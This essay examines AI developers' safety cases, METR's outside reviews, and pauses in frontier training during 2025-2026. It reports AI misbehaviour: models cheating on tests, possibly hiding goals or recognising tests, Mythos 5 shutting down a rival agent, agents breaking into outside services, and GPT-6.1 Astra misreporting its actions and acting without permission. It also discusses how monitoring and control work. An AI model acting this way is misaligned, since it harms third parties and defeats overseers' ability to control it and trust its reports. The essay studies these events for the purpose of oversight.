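In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety case components for a hypothetical future model too capable for a simple argument that it couldn't cause harm. The developer can't rule out that the model could sabotage the company's work, behave differently when it recognises a test, or undermine the systems that monitor it. This makes ordinary safety tests hard to trust.

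One sketch relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The developer looks for internal patterns associated with deception or harmful plans and monitors for them while the model is in use. To check that this works, researchers deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether the patterns appear each time. They never use the patterns to train the real model, since it might learn to avoid producing them. The other sketches rely on controls around the model and on an analysis of what its training rewarded.

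The company did not think any of the sketches fully dealt with the risk. It set no maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe, and said that a complete safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. The sketches are weak evidence about any real model because their experimental results are invented and optimistic, but they are still useful as an early statement of what the company thought it would have to prove.

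### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic's first report of this kind on real models covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and concluded that the risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The company considered nine routes to catastrophe, including deliberately poor safety research, hidden weaknesses in code and interference with government decisions. It made three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably cover its tracks on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

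METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report's conclusion and its claim about unreliability, and mostly agrees with the other two claims. Its main objection is that the model might pursue bad aims without spelling them out in its written reasoning, though METR thought this unlikely in a model with such limited ability.

METR had access to the full text, an internal review and some unpublished evidence. Anthropic (2025) says it removed passages from the public version if they would help people misuse models or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. METR found these cuts small and reasonable.

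The most valuable part of the review may have been a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because such pressure could teach the model to conceal its motives. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had read only the finished document would probably have missed this.

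Some answers remained hard to check. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen their employer's replies to the checklist, which is a good way to catch a misleading answer. It interviewed only one and found no substantial inconsistency. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor. The report had improved, though the two lists aren't strictly comparable because some of the final issues were new.

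### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 covered eight routes to catastrophe and reached the same verdict, that the risk was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with the overall conclusion but was "Uncertain" about a central claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably recognise many of those tests as artificial. It had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in 19 runs of METR's own tests, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

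METR also objected to the evidence about the model's abilities. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer measure how capable it was. Anthropic relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

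The same survey was the main evidence for the section on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first of its periodic reports on all its models. METR (2026) found that the company had miscounted, because one of the five never directly answered the question. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so the survey would have produced the same result if all 15 of the others had privately put the chance at 40 per cent. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that following up only with people who had given worrying answers could have biased the result. It also criticises the argument for leaving out AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it.

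METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and that evidence alone would probably have led it to reject the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) explains that its confidence in the sabotage report also depended partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Public use is sensible evidence for a reviewer judging whether the model is safe, but nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the model, because it didn't exist until afterwards.

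Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. Three days later, Anthropic corrected several passages. One correction clarified that its mock attacks had tested one key component of its training monitoring rather than the whole system. Anthropic kept its conclusion, but the evidence for it was narrower than readers of the first version might have thought.

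### The report of August 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the newest in the series, covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons in 186 pages. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of how its model Mythos 5 behaved in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one test, the model shut down a competing AI agent. The *Risk Report* also covers "Model 2", which Anthropic used internally but had not released.

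The misalignment argument has eight main claims. The key one is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it:

- experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely";
- experiments with deliberately bad training make it "somewhat unlikely";
- the training of these particular models makes it "somewhat unlikely"; and
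- the company's alignment tests make it "unlikely".

Four modest reasons to think a model is well aligned can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose experience with earlier models leaves a 20 per cent chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of the other three findings is three times as likely if the model is well aligned as if it isn't. If the findings are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 108 (4 × 3 × 3 × 3), a chance of about 0.9 per cent. If all three depend on the same tests, they may count for little more than one finding, which would leave odds of about 1 to 12, or nearly 8 per cent. A reviewer would therefore want to know how much the four reasons overlap, especially because Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the model does have hidden misalignment.

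According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, the company disclosed in the report an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that detect requests about chemical and biological weapons. It hadn't noticed the gap before and changed its earlier risk assessment because of it. A gap that long must have opened before the February report came out. METR couldn't have caught it because it reviewed other sections. Even a reviewer of the right section might have missed it if they read the argument without checking that the classifiers were on.

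The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reader who compares only the old and new conclusions would miss that they are based on different thresholds.

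### More access for reviewers, less for readers

METR has published two reviews of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe theirs, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They saw only the company's internal version of the report. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

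METR had much more access for its work on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is serious because a company sets an early-warning threshold so that it can act while the risk is still low.

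Readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's view. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the missing details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

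This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, and few people would want a safety review to guide faster AI development. But the public then has to trust METR's judgement much as it had to trust Anthropic's. METR is in a better position to be trusted. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

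The terms of review also affect what the public learns. Anthropic could veto both of METR's reviews from the first half of 2026 and the misalignment review in October, but didn't. In the earlier two cases, METR could say that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if one had never appeared. For the November work, METR says that Anthropic could redact non-public information and that METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises a METR team access similar to an employee's, and names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators.

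### Comparing the cases

| Case | Dangers covered | Stated conclusion | What outsiders could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2025 | Scheming, through three kinds of sabotage | Model almost certainly incapable | The argument and the tests, but few details of the deployment |
| Anthropic pilot, 2025 | Nine routes to sabotage | Very low but not negligible | Nearly all of the report; METR saw the rest and some internal evidence |
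| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Eight routes to sabotage | Very low but not negligible | The report with five redactions; METR saw those passages and asked more than two dozen questions |
| Anthropic, February 2026, research section | AI that automates research | Very low | A summary of the survey; METR saw the questions |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | Low for misalignment and for automated research | A redacted report of 186 pages; METR saw much more about research |

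The August report is close to the length that Anthropic predicted in 2024, and its misalignment section alone takes up more than 60 pages. That allows a more detailed argument than DeepMind's, but readers often get only a summary of Anthropic's evidence, while they can run DeepMind's tests themselves. A short case with tests that anyone can repeat may be more useful to an outsider than a long one without them.

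DeepMind and Anthropic chose which safety cases to write and publish, so the published ones can't show how common good or bad cases are. METR reached a verdict on five Anthropic documents or sections and agreed with the overall conclusion each time. Even if those five were a random sample and METR was right about all of them, as many as 45 per cent of such conclusions could be wrong, because there would still be about a 5 per cent chance (0.55⁵) of drawing five correct ones. METR also already had reason to consider the models fairly safe, so its reviews can't show what would happen if a reviewer concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not asked for one.

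Outside review can find mistakes in safety cases. METR found a miscounted survey in a report that Anthropic had also reviewed internally, and METR's questions about the pilot report led Anthropic to correct an answer about training. Cases that no outsider has read may well contain similar mistakes.

### How long the work took

Neither company appears to have published how long any of these cases took to write. The times for review are better documented.

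| Case | Time to write | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2025 | Not published | About four person-months, spread over three months |
| Anthropic pilot, 2025 | Not published | 20 August to 28 October, or 69 days |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Not published | 14 days to a first draft, 29 to publication |
| Anthropic, February 2026, research section | Not published | 39 days to a first draft, 63 to publication |
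| Anthropic, Mythos Preview update | Not published | None published when Anthropic corrected it in April |
| Anthropic, August 2026, misalignment | Not published | Published 67 days after the report; working time not stated |
| Anthropic, August 2026, research section | Not published | About 11 weeks of access to data; published 83 days after the report |

METR's times include waiting for answers and for Anthropic to check the text. They therefore show how long a company would have to wait if it couldn't go ahead without a review, but they are a poor guide to how many hours of work a review needs.

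DeepMind meant its safety case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for four months. If a three-month review had started the day the case was published, people could have relied on the reviewed case for one month. The actual review came out almost a year after the case.

A shortage of reviewers would make the wait longer. A team that takes 69 days per review and does one at a time can finish five a year. If the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored each published two reports a year, the team would receive 24, and its backlog would grow by 19 reports a year.

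The work can be fairly quick. Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks do 78 person-days of work. Working full time, they could finish in 13 working days if they could divide the tasks evenly. Barrett and colleagues noticed many of the main problems on their first reading. With closer contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information before spending three months on it.

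## The AI companies' conduct in 2025 and 2026: when the documents came

Even a quick review can affect a decision only if the company has written something to review before it decides. Outsiders can check this for public releases, because companies announce them and date their system cards. Training and internal use are much harder to check, since companies seldom say when they finished assessing a model's risks or when staff first used it.

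### Ten models and their dates

The table covers ten models from five developers. A dash marks a date that the company does not appear to have published.

| Model | First known internal use | Risk assessment | Release | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | — | — | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | — | Before release, according to Google; scheming case in May | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | Mid-April 2025 |
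| Meta Llama 4 | — | — | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | — | — | 14 April 2025 | None |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | — | By release; sabotage report in October | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| xAI Grok 4 | — | — | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | By about May 2026 | Existing tests, then new ones after a pause | Unreleased in July 2026 | — |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | By August 2026 | Risk report of August 2026 | Unreleased when the report came out | — |
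| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | By early August 2026 | 6 August (preliminary); Critical by 1 September | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026, with later changes |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | By 28 September 2026 | Cancelled | — |

Several of the 2025 models are in the table because critics had complained about them, so the table can't show how common late cards are. OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, 23 days before publishing its card. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after release, and xAI published the one for Grok 4 after six weeks. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1.

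OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested Gemini before release, but considered the first version experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but no results appeared until August.

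Two of these answers depend on how the company classified its own model. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same month as GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", but OpenAI also decides which models are frontier models. A DOE contractor, by contrast, needs the department's approval to move a facility below Category 3. OpenAI also listed deep research among the releases for which it had already published its findings, so it apparently didn't count a three-week gap as a failure.

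A company can finish its tests before release and write them up afterwards, so a late card doesn't prove that the assessment was late. But readers can't tell whether that happened or the review was rushed. In 2025 there were reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests may well save weeks without missing much, but outsiders would need the results, and preferably the test dates, to know.

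All four cases came before California began to require a transparency report at release, so a six-week gap like xAI's would now be hard to defend.

OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of release but kept changing it. According to the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified on 9 September which alignment tests it had built after training. It also added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. The day after the launch, Forlini reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that OpenAI had raised some of Astra's scores and was still changing others.

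The log is good practice, because readers can see what changed and when. The warning about reliability matters more than the corrected scores, because it affects how far readers can rely on the alignment tests. OpenAI's reviewers may have known about this limit before the release, but the public had a less cautious argument for the first six days after it.

### When staff first used Astra

A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, so it matters whether staff were using Astra before anyone had rated it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI says it concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities. It based this on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It does not say when staff got access.

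Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that OpenAI's staff got Astra in late July. He bases this on an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rises from roughly $150 in July to about $600 by late August. If he is right, staff used Astra for a week or two before the finding. But a new tool for running several agents at once could have caused the same jump, and the chart doesn't break down spending by model.

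Internal use was substantial by then. OpenAI (2026) estimates that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, counting a day as eight hours. Before June the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people.

According to the system card, a new Astra model must now pass tests before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. OpenAI introduced this requirement during the events of the summer, but the card doesn't give the date. To establish whether the first Astra model went through these tests before staff used it, one would need that date and the date staff first used the model, and neither is public.

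Outsiders have had some access to unreleased models elsewhere. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. xAI did not take part. METR examined the risk of AI agents inside these companies acting against their developers' intentions. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, whatever stage each company's models had reached, so it does not show that METR examined the models before staff started using them.

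### OpenAI from May to August 2026

OpenAI's first known pause of 2026 involved the model for long-running tasks, which had behaved badly during internal use. OpenAI already had testing before deployment and limited, monitored access. Afterwards, it added new tests and began monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions.

OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and the ones they missed were minor, but it gives no numbers. Safeguards built around past failures should do well on those same failures, so the replay is weak evidence about new failures. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, after staff had been using the model again for several weeks.

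In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had some warning.

At the time, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL training, which it considered the riskiest activities, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company later said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. This claim is based on OpenAI's own tests after the event. If the claim is correct, OpenAI had protected its customers' use of its models better than its own research, even though a model under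 test may be less well understood than one on sale.

OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, and examined the remaining jobs one at a time. This was an emergency measure, and OpenAI doesn't cite an earlier rule that required it. The wider monitoring requirement came afterwards.

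Astra is the clearest case of an existing rule taking effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The company paused the Astra work that didn't meet its stricter controls and let the rest continue. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI was acting on test results rather than harm the model had already done.

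But the framework did not specify those safeguards in detail. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements in the weeks since the July incident. The requirement to have safeguards was therefore in place beforehand, but staff worked out much of their content after they needed it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. The company released the model two days later.

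OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Axios reported that the pause included work on Astra and its future versions. OpenAI gave no start or end date. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, Sam Altman explained the decision by saying that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outstripped safety. That promise was too general for anyone to work out when training would stop or for how long.

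The largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. This was closer to a proper hold point because OpenAI said it was waiting for evidence from smaller runs about how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. In August it named the kinds of evidence but no pass mark, so an outsider couldn't have predicted whether a given result would lead to a restart.

### The jobs that had to wait

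By 18 August some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new security rules, but "a significant number" of jobs were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure computers. To clear this backlog, engineers had to rebuild something for each job, whereas DOE's reviewers had documents to read. Unlike at DOE, the work also stopped while it waited, so the delay cost the owner money, as with England's tower blocks, but nobody kept operating under an outdated approval.

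OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. This makes sense, because the company needed that research to finish its other safeguards, and holding it up would have prolonged every other delay. But a job's purpose doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. The July incident happened during a safety test, and a test of hacking ability can be riskier than ordinary training. OpenAI partly addressed this by applying its strictest controls to all cyber-related work as well as to Astra.

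OpenAI said that the new standards had required a lot of engineering and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which added roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models being monitored. A company with a fixed number of computers could therefore run those models only about 83 per cent as much as before (1 ÷ 1.2).

Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A pause in training could easily cost more. OpenAI used over 100,000 specialised chips to train Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a company left 100,000 chips idle for two weeks, and each cost $2 an hour, it would lose about $67 million:

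Cost of idle chips = 100,000 × $2 × 24 × 14 ≈ $67 million

OpenAI's loss may have been much smaller, because smaller training runs and product work continued and could have used some of the chips.

In its August post, OpenAI didn't say how many jobs were waiting, how long the oldest had waited, or how many it was clearing each week. It also didn't say who decided that a job met the rules, or whether anyone could grant an exception. In the system card of 3 September, it refers to the paused work in the past tense, so it may have cleared the queue within 16 days, or it may have dropped some of the jobs. Weekly counts would have shown outsiders which of these happened without revealing anything about the research.

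### The stop in September and the cancelled model

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. This went well beyond the 30-minute rule from August, which required staff to pause only the activity that had set off the alarm.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found weaknesses, OpenAI repaired them, and training resumed on 1 October. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, but they had not verified the company's fixes.

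OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training in late September, while training was still stopped, so the restart could have been their first test. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives the reasons for restarting as security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems. These are good reasons and could have formed most of a safety case, but they don't include a written case that someone had reviewed and approved.

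The restart became public on 23 October, just over three weeks after it happened. InfoCom reports that at the end of November, TechCrunch was asking OpenAI whether the pause was still in effect. Journalists who follow the company closely could not easily tell whether it was training its most powerful models.

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, and told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not among those it had paused. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about which actions it had taken. It also carried out tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

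OpenAI had alignment tests before it decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and no public accident forced the decision. This makes the cancellation the best evidence in the OpenAI record that a review before release can change a decision. Altman called it part of the "normal course" of business, since users would not have liked the model. That weakens the evidence a little, because a company has commercial reasons to withhold a model that misleads its customers. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had withheld a model that customers wanted. OpenAI also plans to train the same base model further, so it cancelled the release but not the line of research.

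### Anthropic's summer and its delayed training run

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had got into three outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations from July. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks before resuming part of that work. By then Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and no activity had to wait for its risk reports. Like OpenAI's stop in July, the halt and the pause look like responses to events.

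Anthropic later delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's essay explaining that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then met, and wanted at least six weeks to improve both. Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, led to the decision. In September, he had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing down to give efforts to prevent risks time to keep up.

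On this account, Anthropic set the requirement before the training run, and the run had to wait for it. No other stop in these records clearly followed that order. But the company wrote the new standard shortly before the run, when the schedule was already set, and its existing policy did not require the delay. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

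Several readers of the essay wondered how much Anthropic really gave up by delaying. One suggested that it might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would have a strong reason to expose a false announcement this public. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which fits either explanation.

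The other measures are harder to dismiss as ordinary scheduling. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret because the issues could range from trivial to serious, but moving experienced people to this work clearly takes capacity away from model development.

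### When outsiders heard

| Work the company stopped | Stopped | Restarted | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal use of the long-horizon model | — | Several weeks before 20 July | 20 July, after the restart |
| OpenAI, code and internet tools in research computers | After the July incident | In stages, from soon afterwards | By 18 August |
| OpenAI, RL training of its latest models for release | — | After two weeks | 18 August |
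| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | By 18 August | 28 August | 18 August, during the hold |
| OpenAI, training and internal use of frontier models | 20 September | 1 October | Late September; restart on 23 October |
| Anthropic, external cybersecurity evaluations | July | — | By 31 August |
| Anthropic, higher-risk RL environments | — | In part, after several weeks | By 31 August |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model | Start moved from November | January 2027 at the earliest | 30 November, during the delay |

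Nearly all of these dates and reasons come from the companies themselves, which had reason to present the stops as careful decisions. Outsiders could not have checked the less flattering details, such as how long staff argued about whether to stop. Google, Meta and xAI are missing from the table because they have left no comparable dated record of stopping training. They may have had fewer problems, stopped less readily, or said less. A company that publishes its pauses can easily look more reckless than one that never mentions any.

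### Did review stop the work, or did accidents?

An optimist could point out that both companies stopped valuable work several times in five months. OpenAI's tests of Astra triggered a rule the company had written long before, and it ended a planned release because of its tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic held back a training run without citing an accident. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. A six-week delay is also serious when, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

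The dates also support a less flattering explanation, that the safeguards were reactions to failures. Monitoring of all tool-using RL runs, stronger isolation, written safety cases for training and the ban on live internet access all came after an incident or failure that made the need obvious. Older industries have often done the same. For example, Britain required offshore safety cases only after Piper Alpha. OpenAI wrote its rules in weeks, while the offshore regulator took years. But OpenAI had its next serious incident 33 days after announcing the August rules, so the quickly written rules were still incomplete.

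Both explanations are partly right. The companies could plainly stop training when their leaders wanted to, but the record shows almost no training run stopped because a reviewer found a flaw in the argument for it. In July and September the leaders were responding to something that had already gone wrong, and would presumably have acted even without a safety document. The Astra finding comes closest to a stop by review, though it began with test scores, and a rule then specified how the company should respond to them.

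The public record probably understates how often review worked. If a reviewer persuaded a team in March to drop a dangerous experiment, neither company would necessarily have told anyone, and there would be no incident to reveal it. The record may also understate the failures. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has looked back through its models' activity since July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

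The companies also made each of these decisions themselves. In late September, Florida's attorney general tried to force a stop from outside by asking a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies. Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by thezvi, thinks OpenAI wrongly assumes that RL must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks it should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems. That standard is very demanding, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case should.

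Anthropic's decision in January should be a better test than anything in 2026. Mynavi News reports that the company will postpone pretraining again if its safety and security improvements are not good enough by then. To judge the result, outsiders would need to know what standard Anthropic set and whether it changed that standard as the date approached. The METR staff to whom Anthropic has promised access similar to an employee's could find this out, and could publish it if the company lets them.
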